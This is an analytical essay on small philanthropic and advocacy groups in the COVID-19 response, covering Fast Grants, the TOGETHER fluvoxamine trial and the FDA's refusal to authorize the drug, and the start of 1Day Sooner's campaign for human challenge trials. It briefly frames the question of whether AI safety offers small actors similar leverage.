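# Small philanthropic and nonstate actors in the COVID-19 response, and whether AI safety offers them similar leverage

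## What the official response left undone, and what counts as a small actor

COVID-19 appeared in China in December 2019 and reached most of the world within a few months. Governments, international bodies and large drug companies carried out most of the response, which included closing schools and businesses, buying tests, paying for research and developing vaccines. Much smaller groups also responded. Some funded laboratories or counted cases, others campaigned for masks, designed ventilators or promoted drugs, and one set out to make its own vaccine. Many of their founders believed that the large institutions were moving too slowly and had left useful things undone.

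The COVID-19 pandemic is a good case for studying whether a few people with little money can change the course of a crisis when large institutions are slow. The official steps have dates, so an outsider's contribution can be compared with them. The same question arises in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, where small independent organizations work beside companies and governments with far more money.

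### The course of the pandemic

The official dates for the first months come mainly from *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The vaccine dates come from *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

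| Date | The virus and the official response | Small groups starting work |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | China publishes the virus's genome. The first confirmed US case comes on 20 January, and HHS declares a public health emergency on 31 January. | |
| February 2020 | US laboratories receive a faulty test kit. A working one follows late in the month. | |
| March 2020 | The World Health Organization calls the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. The first US lockdowns begin. | The COVID Tracking Project (volunteers counting US cases); campaigners for masks; designers of open-source ventilators; promoters of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine |
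| April 2020 | | Fast Grants (emergency money for scientists); 1Day Sooner (a campaign for trials that infect volunteers on purpose) |
| May 2020 | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme, on 15 May. | |
| Summer 2020 | The first large US vaccine trials begin. | microCOVID (a calculator of personal infection risk); campaigners for cheap rapid tests |
| December 2020 | Two vaccines receive emergency authorization in the US. The first shots follow on 14 December. | |
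| January 2021 | Vaccination widens, but doses are hard to find. | VaccinateCA (volunteers telephoning pharmacies to locate doses) |
| November 2021 to January 2022 | The Omicron variant spreads worldwide, and US cases reach their peak. | Alvea (a start-up working on a vaccine against Omicron) |

Most of these efforts began in March and April 2020, after the first official failures had become visible but before the largest official programme existed.

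### Who normally does what

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, funds much of the medical research at American universities. Scientists apply, other scientists score the applications, and the money usually arrives many months later. *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* (Balaguru, Dun and colleagues, 2022) counted six COVID-19 grants in the first three months of that year and 240 by the end of June. Awards came an average of 151 days after the announcement of a funding opportunity, so a virologist who responded to a mid-April announcement could expect the money in mid-September.

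That average covers only the 266 grants, out of 1,108, that the researchers could match to an announcement. The rest belonged to ongoing projects, where money may have moved faster. The wait was also short by NIH's usual standards, since it averaged 606 days in a random sample of 20 grants from 2018 and 2019. NIH didn't fully control the timing either, because special appropriations from Congress supplied 91% of the $2.2 billion it spent on COVID-19 research in 2020. According to *Analysis of National Institutes of Health Funding for the COVID-19 Pandemic*, NIH made 2,401 COVID-19 grants worth $4.2 billion in 2020 and 2021, so the gap it left was mostly a delay in funding.

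The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks disease, advises the public, and traditionally develops the first American test for a new pathogen. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes how the COVID-19 test went wrong. The laboratory assigned to develop it in January 2020 had two or three scientists and a yearly budget of roughly $200,000 to $300,000. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some part-time. To save time, a second CDC laboratory made both the chemicals for the test and the viral material for checking it, which it normally kept separate because one can contaminate the other.

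NPR's *CDC Report* (2020) revealed that a final quality check on 6 February suggested the kit could fail 33% of the time. CDC released it anyway, and within days some public health laboratories could not get it to work. CDC's own inquiry did not determine whether contamination or a process error caused the problem. CDC still had a working kit within two months of the genome's publication, which it said was faster than for earlier diseases.

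The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines, tests and medical devices may go on sale. It had expected CDC's test kit to cover the country's early needs. When the kit failed, many laboratories spent weeks without an authorized test they could use. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that FDA was slow to notice how little testing was going on, partly because it had so little contact with the laboratories. FDA then relaxed its requirements, and some bad tests reached the market. Both the delay and the looser requirements did harm, which matters when judging an outside group's complaint that a regulator is slow.

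The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments and declares international emergencies, but it cannot order a country to do anything. WHO did not advise governments to encourage the general public to wear masks until 5 June 2020, and then only where the virus was spreading widely and people could not keep apart. By then, several European countries had required masks in shops or on public transport for weeks.

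Some official programmes were fast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* cites NIH's own RADx programme, which paid to develop new tests. Operation Warp Speed was another fast programme, and by far the largest.

### Trials, emergency authorization and ethics review

A new vaccine normally passes through three phases of clinical trial. In phase 1, researchers give it to a small group of healthy volunteers, usually fewer than 100, and watch for side effects as they raise the dose. Phase 2 involves a few dozen to several hundred people and provides the first real evidence on whether the vaccine works. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to thousands, including people at higher risk of infection, to gather fuller evidence on safety and effectiveness. Each phase is expensive, especially the later ones, so companies prefer to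 see the results of one before paying for the next. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), the whole process takes ten years or longer.

Operation Warp Speed, which HHS ran with the Department of Defense, used public money to shorten vaccine development. The programme supported six vaccine candidates built on three different technologies, so that it would not depend on any one of them succeeding. Companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and they began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, its doses would be wasted, and in some cases the government had agreed to bear that loss. Two of the six had authorization by the end of 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus, and each showed about 95% efficacy in its trial.

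Neither had full approval at that point. Both reached the public through an emergency use authorization (EUA), by which FDA permits the use of an unapproved product, or of an approved product for a new purpose, during a declared emergency. The HHS secretary has to open the door first, by declaring that circumstances justify such authorizations. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* lists four declarations for COVID-19: tests on 4 February 2020, respirators on 2 March, other medical devices on 24 March, and drugs and biological products, a class that includes vaccines, on 27 March. FDA may then authorize a particular product if it meets four legal conditions:

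1. The disease is serious or life-threatening.
2. On the available evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
3. The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains that the second condition for an EUA, that a product "may be effective", requires less evidence than the "effectiveness" a product must show for ordinary approval, and that the agency can consider animal and laboratory data alongside clinical trials. This legal standard is only a minimum. For COVID-19 vaccines, FDA wanted phase 3 results that showed safety and effectiveness in "a clear and compelling manner", according to GAO. Developers of tests, repurposed drugs and vaccines could therefore all seek EUAs in 2020 but face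 very different demands for evidence.

These emergency powers have lasted years longer than the emergency. The declarations for tests and other devices end on 26 December 2026, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Emergency Use Authorization* (2026). Those for drugs and biological products end on 29 June 2027, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*.

An EUA comes late in a product's development, but an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve a trial before it can enrol anyone. The IRB, usually a university or hospital committee, reads the study plan and consent form, weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits, and can demand changes or refuse approval. It is held accountable for harm to people in the study, but not for harm to patients elsewhere who wait longer for a result, of whom there are many in a pandemic. The founders of Fast Grants, writing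 for the venture capital firm a16z (2021), blamed IRBs and similar university offices for the fact that very few of the American drug trials they had funded took place.

### Small actors, leverage and counterfactual impact

Here, a "small actor" is a group outside government and large industry whose budget and staff are tiny compared with those of the agencies and firms in the same field. Fast Grants was among the richest. According to a16z, it raised over $50 million in 2020 and had four part-time staff and 20 reviewers, who each worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours. NIH's budget that year was $45.3 billion, about 900 times as much, and Operation Warp Speed had committed about $13 billion by the end of December, about 260 times as much. Other groups, such as the COVID Tracking Project and microCOVID, relied largely on volunteers.

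Nobody has to wait for a small actor or take its advice, and it usually needs somebody else's permission or cooperation before its work reaches a patient. A low budget is not enough to make an actor small. The CDC laboratory behind the faulty test had far less money than Fast Grants, but it had the standing of a federal agency, and the whole country waited for its kit.

Leverage means an effect on the outcome that is large relative to the money and people used. If Fast Grants had achieved one nine-hundredth of what NIH achieved in 2020, that might still be a great deal of good science, but each dollar would have done about as much in either place, so Fast Grants would have shown no leverage over NIH. To have leverage, a small group must find something the large institutions are missing, or do something much sooner than they would.

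Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the actor. Most disputes about these groups are about what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. Suppose a laboratory wants to find out whether a saliva sample works as well as a nasal swab for detecting the virus. A donor pays for the study in April, and the laboratory has the answer in June. If no one else would ever have paid, the donor's counterfactual impact is the answer itself. If the laboratory's university would have paid in October, the answer would have come in December, so the donor's impact is getting it six months earlier. This second kind of impact is acceleration, which means making something happen earlier than it otherwise would.

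Acting sooner can matter a great deal in an epidemic. Six months of easier testing might have saved many lives in 2020, before there were vaccines, but would have mattered much less in 2023.

In this example, suppose the university would never have paid for the study, but a second laboratory was about to publish the same finding in July. The first laboratory's study would not have happened without the donor, but the donor would have brought the answer forward by only a month. A scientist who says "we could not have done this without the grant" may therefore be right about the project, but that tells us little about how much the grant affected the pandemic. When the founders of Fast Grants surveyed their recipients, most said roughly this, though the founders thought it quite possible that most of the projects would have found money eventually.

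A small actor's leverage can also cause harm. A handful of doctors can persuade a large public to take a useless drug with very little money, and a group that doesn't need a committee's approval can act on a bad idea as quickly as a good one. Several of the groups that started work in 2020 achieved little, and some did harm. They are included among the cases because a donor or volunteer deciding whether to back a new group needs to know how often such groups fail, as well as what a successful one can achieve.

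## Fast Grants and the drug trial it paid for

Fast Grants was a private fund for scientists working on COVID-19. Its founders wanted to choose projects in two days, whereas NIH took months. *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* (Stiffman, 2023) traces the idea to a conversation in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. They and a third founder, the Berkeley bioengineer Patrick Hsu, asked leading scientists how they were paying for COVID-19 work. Many were still waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants.

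The scheme opened on 7 April, about ten days after the founders had the idea. They could move so quickly because they used an existing organization, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Mercatus already ran Emergent Ventures, a programme of quick grants outside biomedicine, so it could already take donations and pay recipients. It kept less than 3% of the money for its own costs.

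### From a short form to a grant

The founders' account for a16z and the scheme's own page, Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, describe the process:

1. A scientist filled in a form that took less than 30 minutes. Applicants had to run their own laboratory or research programme at an academic institution, in any country. They also had to be working already on a project that could help within six months, and to need more money for it.
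2. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, graded the applications. At least three reviewers read every application that won money. They did not have to agree, and a project could succeed if one or two of them thought it very much worth funding.
3. The applicant got a decision within 48 hours. For a second call, which opened on 12 July, the founders lengthened this to 14 days, because the obvious projects had started by then and reviewers wanted to look harder at the new ones.
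4. A grant of $10,000 to $500,000 followed as soon as the university could receive it. The university could take no more than 10% for overheads.
5. The scientist could spend the money on any COVID-19 research. In return, the scheme asked for a monthly update, which could be a single paragraph, and for a free public copy of each paper when it went to a journal.

A successful NIH application, by comparison, usually passes 10 to 20 scientists and officials in three phases of review.

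The founders had expected a few hundred applications at most. They received 4,000 in the first week and more than 6,000 in all, and made just over 260 grants from the $50 million they raised. About one applicant in 23 received a grant, and the average grant was roughly $190,000. If the reviewers each worked the 20 to 40 hours the founders estimate, they had four to eight minutes for each application, so they can't have read most of them closely. The founders admit that looking for promising projects quickly made the process somewhat less fair, but they doubt more time would have changed many decisions. Following up with the rejected applicants would test that belief and show how many found money elsewhere.

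At least one early decision took longer than 48 hours. Jonathan Maguire, a Toronto paediatrician studying COVID-19 in families, waited ten days for approval and four more for the money (Borthwick, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, 2022). Two weeks from application to payment is still very fast for a research grant.

Fast Grants ran out of money while good applications were still coming in, and had to stop accepting new ones. Most of its money came from rich individuals, many of them in technology. Several gave a million dollars or more without speaking to the founders. Few organizations contributed, and the founders suspect that the project looked too odd to them. One that did was the Thistledown Foundation, which Shopify's Tobias Lütke and his wife Fiona McKean had set up to work on carbon removal. It gave $5 million for Canadian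 researchers, which paid for 23 grants.

### What the grants sped up

The recipients worked on antibodies, ways of cleaning masks for reuse, animal models, home tests, and the genetics of severe disease, among other things. One of the best-known grants went to SalivaDirect, a saliva test from Yale. Another went to Addgene, a nonprofit that supplies laboratories with biological materials, and kept it running after laboratory closures left it short of money.

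At least nine of the listed grants were for new vaccines. John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa, used one to turn his team's cancer-fighting viruses into a COVID-19 vaccine, which he couldn't have done with his cancer funding. His results in mice and monkeys came out in December 2021, a year after the first Americans were vaccinated. The project did produce a biosensor that other laboratories used to screen drugs, and it helped Bell win a major grant from Canada's public health research funder. The founders concede that Fast Grants did not change the vaccine timeline, and that vaccines were the most important part of the response.

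The founders make a stronger claim for the rest. In a survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The founders don't report how many recipients replied, and those who did were describing their own benefactor. The founders' own best judgment was more cautious than the recipients' answers. They thought some quite important work, mostly on testing and treatment, happened perhaps six months sooner.

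There is some reason to think the grants usually sped up research rather than rescued it. The founders had expected scientists at the top universities to find money easily and had hoped to discover neglected people elsewhere, but a large share of the grants went to places like Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. Many of these recipients had little or no other COVID-19 funding when they applied, a sign of how slow the usual funders were in April 2020. Still, scientists like these were also the most likely to have won money later.

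### The sixfold rise in sequencing

Laboratories can detect a new variant's spread by reading the genomes of viruses from a broad sample of patients. The US did little of this in 2020. The founders wrote that Fast Grants paid several leading sequencing laboratories and "helped enable roughly a sixfold increase" in national surveillance around the beginning of 2021.

*Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants Circulating in the United States*, a CDC report, shows that the number of sequences rose from 3,275 in the two weeks ending 2 January 2021 to 25,000 in the two weeks ending 24 April. But CDC, as well as Fast Grants, was putting new money into sequencing. Knight Lab's *U.S. rushes to fill void in viral sequencing*, a reprint of a *Science* article from February 2021, describes CDC contracts worth $12.54 million with four companies, which promised to sequence 6,000 genomes a week by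 the middle of that month. If they did, they would account for more than half of the increase. CDC had also given contracts to seven academic centres the previous autumn, including one of $2.5 million for two institutions in San Diego.

A grant could help a laboratory that already had a supply of samples, but it would have done very little for a centre at Washington University in St. Louis. The centre had been ready to sequence 1,000 samples a week since May 2020. By the following February it had received fewer than 100 in total, because nobody had arranged for hospitals and testing companies to send them. The chief scientist of CDC's sequencing programme said that the sequencing itself was not the slow step. Fast Grants probably made its difference in the months before the federal contracts took effect, but the sixfold increase was for the whole country, and nobody has worked out the grants'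 share of it.

### A trial of many drugs at once

The largest Fast Grant went to Edward Mills of McMaster University in Canada, who co-led a trial in Brazil called TOGETHER. Mills told Borthwick that no traditional funder would have paid for the trial, and that the quick money let the team set up and start recruiting early. The team enrolled its first patient on 2 June 2020, eight weeks after Fast Grants opened, while most of the scheme's American drug trials never began.

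TOGETHER was a platform trial, testing several treatments under one protocol. An ordinary trial compares one drug with a placebo and then closes, so the next drug needs a new protocol, new approvals and new clinics. In TOGETHER, the team could add or drop drugs while the clinics kept recruiting, and could compare more than one drug against the same placebo patients. The team tested mostly old, cheap medicines, including hydroxychloroquine, ivermectin and the diabetes drug metformin.

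One of the drugs was fluvoxamine, an antidepressant that costs about $4 for a ten-day course. It also acts on a receptor that helps control inflammation, and in 2019 it had shown some benefit in animal models of sepsis. In a small American trial in 2020, none of the 80 COVID-19 patients who took it got seriously worse, compared with six of the 72 who took a placebo. The result was promising, but the trial was far too small to establish whether the drug worked.

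Reis, Moreira-Silva and colleagues report the results of TOGETHER's fluvoxamine trial in *Effect of early treatment with fluvoxamine on risk of emergency care* (2021). Between January and August 2021, clinics in 11 Brazilian cities gave fluvoxamine to 741 people and a placebo to 756. All had tested positive, had shown symptoms for no more than a week, and had at least one risk factor for severe disease, such as diabetes, obesity or being over 50. Neither the patients nor the staff treating them knew who was getting the drug.

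The team had set its stopping rules in advance. At each planned look at the data, the statisticians calculated the probability that the drug was better than the placebo. If the probability was below 40%, they could drop the drug. If it reached 97.6%, they could stop early and declare success. In August 2021 fluvoxamine passed the 97.6% threshold, and the trial's independent safety committee recommended that the team stop assigning patients to it. The final probability was 99.8%.

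| Outcome within 28 days | Fluvoxamine (741 people) | Placebo (756 people) | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome: more than six hours in a COVID-19 emergency unit, or transfer to hospital | 79 (11%) | 119 (16%) | Relative risk 0.68 (95% credible interval 0.52 to 0.88) |
| Hospitalization for COVID-19 | 75 (10%) | 97 (13%) | p = 0.10 |
| At least six hours in an emergency unit | 7 (1%) | 36 (5%) | p = 0.0001 |
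| Death | 17 (2%) | 25 (3%) | p = 0.24 |

A relative risk of 0.68 means the fluvoxamine group had about a third fewer bad outcomes. Doctors would have to treat 20 patients like those in the trial to prevent one bad outcome. That would be an excellent bargain for a $4 drug, and in late 2021 the trial looked like one of the best results any small funder had obtained in the pandemic. According to Borthwick, by January 2022 doctors in many countries were prescribing fluvoxamine, and places including Ontario had added it to their clinical guidelines.

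### The dispute over six hours

The table shows why other researchers were less sure. The strong result is for a combined outcome, and one of its two parts is unusual. Trials of COVID-19 drugs commonly counted hospital admissions, but TOGETHER also counted people whom doctors kept under observation in an emergency unit for more than six hours.

Reis and colleagues counted emergency observation as well as hospital admissions because Brazilian hospitals were full during the worst waves, and many patients who would normally have been admitted could not get a bed. The region set up emergency units with 50 to 80 beds, oxygen and ventilators, where people sometimes stayed for days. A trial that counted only hospital admissions would have missed some very sick people. The six hours were supposed to cover only observation that a clinician had recommended, not time in the waiting room, though a sentence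 in the paper's discussion section seems to contradict this.

Emergency stays alone account for 18 of the 40 fewer bad outcomes in the fluvoxamine group, and hospitalizations account for the other 22. The researchers counted patients who had both only once, so subtracting the hospitalizations from the primary outcomes gives the number who had only an emergency stay, which was 4 in the fluvoxamine group and 22 in the placebo group. The difference in hospitalizations also favors fluvoxamine, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

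The paper also reports a much more striking difference among patients who took more than 80% of their pills, with one death in the fluvoxamine group and 12 in the placebo group. According to The Hospitalist, the journal's reviewers had asked for this analysis, which was not in the original protocol. It is weak evidence because it leaves out the 193 people in the fluvoxamine group who did not take most of their pills, who accounted for 16 of that group's 17 deaths. Most likely, people stopped taking pills because they were getting worse, so leaving them out makes the drug look better than it was. Random assignment protects against this sort of error only if everyone is included in the analysis.

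### The FDA's refusal

Fluvoxamine is a generic drug, so no company had much to gain from a new use for it. In December 2021, David Boulware, an infectious disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, asked the FDA for an emergency use authorization (EUA), based mainly on the TOGETHER trial. The FDA turned him down in May 2022, even though an EUA requires less evidence than full approval. *FDA declines to authorize common antidepressant as COVID treatment* (Leo and Erman, 2022) reported that the agency found the data insufficient to conclude that fluvoxamine "may be effective" in preventing severe disease or hospitalization.

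Healio's *FDA declines request for fluvoxamine to be used as COVID-19 treatment* (2022) gives the reasons from the agency's 25-page memo. The FDA accepted that the trial had met its primary endpoint but attributed the result mainly to the emergency stays. It was unsure how the researchers had assessed these stays and whether the six-hour threshold mattered to patients. It found no persuasive benefit for hospitalizations alone or for hospitalizations and deaths together. Three other trials and some data from ordinary medical practice did not strengthen the case, because they were poorly suited to the question or showed no effect.

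Emergency stays made up 18 of the 40 prevented outcomes in the published counts, so "mainly" is a little strong. More importantly, the FDA was right that the trial had no statistically convincing result without those stays.

Boulware thought the agency was applying a double standard. It had let Merck count "hospitalization or more than 24 hours of acute care" in the trial of its antiviral molnupiravir, which received an EUA in December 2021. But in February 2022 it asked Boulware for data on hospitalization alone. If a day of acute care is a fair substitute for hospitalization in a drug company's trial, it seems fair in a trial of a generic too. His complaint supports reanalyzing the Brazilian data with the 24-hour limit, but it doesn't justify TOGETHER's own endpoint, which used a much shorter limit of six hours.

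The refusal also came late. Boulware conceded that fluvoxamine mattered less in the US by then, since most people had some protection from vaccines and many pharmacies stocked Pfizer's antiviral Paxlovid. He thought it could still be useful in poorer countries, where most people had no effective treatment. The day after news of the refusal, Cytel, which had done TOGETHER's statistics, announced in *Society of Clinical Trials names TOGETHER "Trial of the Year"* (2022) that the trial had won the society's award for 2021. By then TOGETHER had enrolled more than 6,000 patients and spread to the Democratic Republic of Congo, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam.

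### What later trials found

*Fluvoxamine for the Early Treatment of COVID-19* (Guo, Harari and colleagues, 2022) combined TOGETHER with two smaller North American trials and found a 31% lower risk of getting worse with fluvoxamine. TOGETHER supplied 87% of the weight, so the pooled result was not much of an independent check. Two of the five researchers had also co-written the TOGETHER paper, and a third had sat on the trial's safety committee. When they counted only hospitalizations, the reduction fell to 21% and was no longer statistically significant.

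Two large American trials then reported no benefit. COVID-OUT, which the University of Minnesota sponsored, tested fluvoxamine, metformin and ivermectin, and compared 329 people on fluvoxamine with 324 on a placebo. ACTIV-6, an NIH trial, compared 670 people with 607. *Trial Sequential Analysis and Updated Meta-Analysis of Fluvoxamine on Clinical Deterioration* (Yu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) added both to the earlier evidence, for a total of six trials and 4,178 patients. The odds of getting worse were 19% lower with fluvoxamine, but the range of uncertainty ran from 41% lower to 11% higher. Together, the six trials were big enough to make a 30% reduction in risk very unlikely, but too small to confirm or exclude a reduction of 10% or 20%.

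The American trials used half the daily dose given in TOGETHER, and more than half of their patients were vaccinated, compared with about 6% in Brazil. Yu and colleagues therefore analyzed the two kinds of trial separately. In the four trials of unvaccinated people, the odds of getting worse were 34% lower with fluvoxamine. In the two American trials they were 9% higher, with a wide margin of error. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. It is quite possible that fluvoxamine gave modest help to unvaccinated people at high risk in 2021, and that few such people were left by the time anyone could test this.

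*Healing Treatments in COVID-19 Patients* reports that, as of July 2023, the Infectious Diseases Society of America advised doctors to use fluvoxamine only within a clinical trial, and that other international guidelines did not recommend it.

NIH's trial gives a rough idea of what would have happened without Fast Grants. In early 2022 its organizers expected to finish late that year, while TOGETHER had published in October 2021. So the grant brought a large trial's answer forward by about a year, in a population that NIH's trial could no longer have studied. TOGETHER's results on other drugs add to the knowledge gained, since reliable evidence that a popular drug does not work is also useful. The benefit to patients is much harder to establish, because it depends on whether the drug works at all and on how many people took it in the few months when doctors favoured it. Reis and colleagues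 name Fast Grants and the Rainwater Charitable Foundation as funders but don't give the trial's cost, so there is no figure for either the benefit or the cost from which to calculate benefit per dollar.

### Critics and an older experiment

David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University who studies scientific organizations, told Stiffman that schemes like Fast Grants may be useful in a limited way, but he doubted they would change science as a whole very much. Some scientists he had interviewed saw them as an extension of the technology industry's taste for disruption, which treated science as another inefficient business to fix, like taxis. The small size of Fast Grants supports Peterson's doubt.

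Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, was more welcoming. He praised the donors for trying new ways of funding research, which he thought the field had done too rarely. But he worried that people who set out to improve science tend to have good ideas and intentions but seldom find out whether their changes worked. His centre received a Fast Grant, and he sits on the board of the Good Science Project, an advocacy group whose largest donors are Collison and his brother John.

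The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of research outside medicine, had been making quick, small grants for years before 2020, at first through a programme called Small Grants for Exploratory Research. A 2013 study by Caroline Wagner and Jeffrey Alexander found that about one in ten of those grants led to transformative results, according to Good Science Project's *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*. NSF replaced the programme in 2009 with two others, EAGER for untested ideas and RAPID for urgent events, and its director urged staff to spend up to 5% of their budgets on them. Spending on the two programmes has never come close to that level, and it stayed below 3% even in 2020, when RAPID paid for a lot of COVID-19 work.

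So a federal agency had the tool, had good evidence that it worked, and still used it sparingly. This fits the Fast Grants founders' explanation that their choices were obvious and their one unusual achievement was finding a way to pay for them. It also suggests that showing a large funder a better method will not be enough to change it. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal to give half of NSF's usual spending on these grants, some $50–100 million a year, to full-time managers. Mills, who had benefited more than anyone from Fast Grants, doubted that the staff of an established agency could run such a scheme.

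### Imitators, and who has checked the results

Fast Grants had spent all its money by January 2022, but other funders have adopted parts of its method. Impetus Grants, for research on ageing, began in September 2021. The Arc Institute, which Collison and Hsu helped to start that year with $650 million in pledges, shares Fast Grants' trust in individual scientists but not its speed, and funds them for eight years at a time. The investment firm Fifty Years offers *Manifest Grants* of $25,000 to $100,000, with a 30-minute form and a decision in 21 days. The Centre for British Progress says in *Fast grants for British Progress* that it modelled its own scheme on Fast Grants. The scheme pays for policy research and makes decisions within two weeks.

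More fast-grant schemes have appeared recently. Tech.eu's *EQT Foundation's fast-track grant program targets rare disease moonshots* (2025) describes grants of €25,000 to €100,000 for work on rare diseases. In 2026 Stanford University began *Fast Grants for AI-Enabled Research*, for social scientists using advanced AI tools, and the Biswas Family Foundation offered up to $100,000 for projects on AI and health, according to fundsforNGOs. Few of these schemes respond to an emergency, and their grants are mostly smaller than the average Fast Grant. They also can't do much about delays inside universities. On its *Fast Grants Program* page, for a scheme with the same closing date as the Biswas one, the University of Calgary asks researchers who want a detailed internal review to submit their application two weeks before the funder's deadline, which is as long as Fast Grants took to decide in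 its second call.

Public funders have done more than Fast Grants to measure what their emergency money achieved. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, hired the consultancy Technopolis to assess its whole COVID-19 programme. The resulting *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19* (2023) compares how quickly projects produced findings. Even a small Viennese fund paid for an outside review, Technopolis Austria's *Evaluation of WWTF COVID-19 Rapid Response Call*. Fast Grants seems to have had no similar evaluation, although its founders said in 2021 that they planned to look more closely at the projects. The Federation of American Scientists still credits Fast Grants and Impetus Grants with "breakthroughs" when arguing for faster funding at NIH.

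The founders found about 356 papers that credited Fast Grants by mid-2021, or roughly seven for every million dollars raised. Researchers at the University of Virginia traced more than 14,600 publications to NIH's COVID-19 grants of 2020 and 2021, or between three and four per million (Medical Xpress, 2024). The comparison is crude, and the difference may have little to do with speed. NIH's spending includes large clinical trials, which are expensive and yield few papers, while many Fast Grants went to laboratories that already had other funding. A paper with three funders also counts once for each of them.

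## 1Day Sooner and the campaign for human challenge trials

The founders of Fast Grants conceded that they had not changed the date of the first vaccines. 1Day Sooner, an advocacy group founded at about the same time, aimed to bring that date forward. It campaigned for human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them under medical supervision. Its founders believed that such trials could show months sooner than an ordinary phase 3 trial whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked.

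Medical researchers have long infected people deliberately to study diseases such as smallpox, influenza and malaria, and Britain's Common Cold Unit infected volunteers with cold viruses from 1946 to 1985. But nobody had set up a challenge study of a new disease during a pandemic.

### Replacing the wait for infections

The idea of running human challenge trials for COVID-19 came from the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith, who published *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* on 31 March 2020. They wanted to shorten phase 3, in which researchers have to wait for enough participants to catch the virus in ordinary life. Most participants never do, partly because many take care to avoid it.

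Some invented but realistic numbers show how long the wait can be. Suppose one unvaccinated person in 500 catches the disease each month, and the researchers want 100 cases in the placebo group. With 3,000 people on the placebo, they would get six cases a month and need well over a year. In a challenge trial, they can choose a dose of virus that infects most unvaccinated people. If it infects 70%, 50 people on a placebo will produce 35 infections within days. If the vaccine is 90% effective, 50 vaccinated people will produce three or four. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, which is why Eyal and colleagues thought that about 100 volunteers might be enough.

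The full route to a licensed vaccine has several more steps:

1. A laboratory grows a batch of the virus that is pure enough to give to people.
2. Researchers give rising doses to unvaccinated volunteers until they find one that infects most of them without making them sicker than a natural infection would. Eyal and colleagues expected this to take several weeks, and thought it could begin before any vaccine was ready to test.
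3. The vaccine goes through the usual early trials of dose, safety and immune response.
4. About 100 new volunteers receive the vaccine or a placebo. Once the vaccine has had time to work, the researchers infect everyone and measure the virus in their throats at least daily. The volunteers stay in isolation until they can no longer infect anyone.
5. If the vaccine works, the researchers give it to at least 3,000 people outside the laboratory and watch for side effects over several months. This group includes the elderly and the chronically ill, whom it would be too dangerous to infect on purpose.

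The last step uses up much of the time the challenge trial saves. It also gives weaker evidence on safety than a very large phase 3 trial. A study of 3,000 vaccinated people has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, but it could easily miss a rarer one. Because only young, healthy people take part in the challenge, researchers must infer from antibody levels whether the vaccine will protect anyone else. Eyal and colleagues thought the whole process might still be several months shorter than the ordinary one.

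### The ethical dispute

Critics replied in the same journal with a letter, *Human Challenge Studies Are Unlikely to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020). They pointed out that researchers generally accept deliberate infection only with diseases that clear up on their own or that doctors can fully treat. In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 had no proven treatment and killed some of those infected, including a few young people.

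Eyal and colleagues based their case largely on consent. Society already lets people risk their health for others when they volunteer as firefighters, donate an organ to a relative or take part in early trials of a drug that can't help them. The researchers also proposed ways to keep the risk low. The study would take only healthy people aged 20 to 45, check repeatedly that they understood the dangers, and guarantee them the best available care. It would recruit in places where the virus was spreading fast, so that many volunteers would probably have caught it anyway.

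That last point is strong when no vaccine is in sight, but it weakens as a vaccine gets closer. A 20-year-old in London in April 2020 could not know when the danger would end. By March 2021, when British researchers infected their first volunteer, the same person could expect a vaccine within months.

Both sides also had to consider that a vaccine might make the disease worse, as some experimental vaccines against the related viruses SARS and MERS had done in animals. Eyal and colleagues proposed infecting small groups one after another and stopping at the first strong sign of trouble, which would expose far fewer people to a harmful vaccine than a phase 3 trial would. Charles Weijer, a bioethicist at Western University in Canada, worried about the effect on people outside the trials. He told Freethink, in *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?*, that if a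 healthy volunteer died in a vaccine challenge trial, people would probably blame the vaccine, whatever the real cause. The volunteers' consent doesn't answer this objection, because a loss of public trust would harm people who had never agreed to the risk.

### From a sign-up form to a campaign

1Day Sooner grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most cost-effective ways of doing good. On 24 March 2020 a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to the movement, sent a draft of the paper to one of the group's future founders. Within a week they had posted a sign-up form for people willing to join a challenge trial. A week later, according to 1Day Sooner, they had 470 names, mostly through a Facebook page and a newsletter that effective altruists read.

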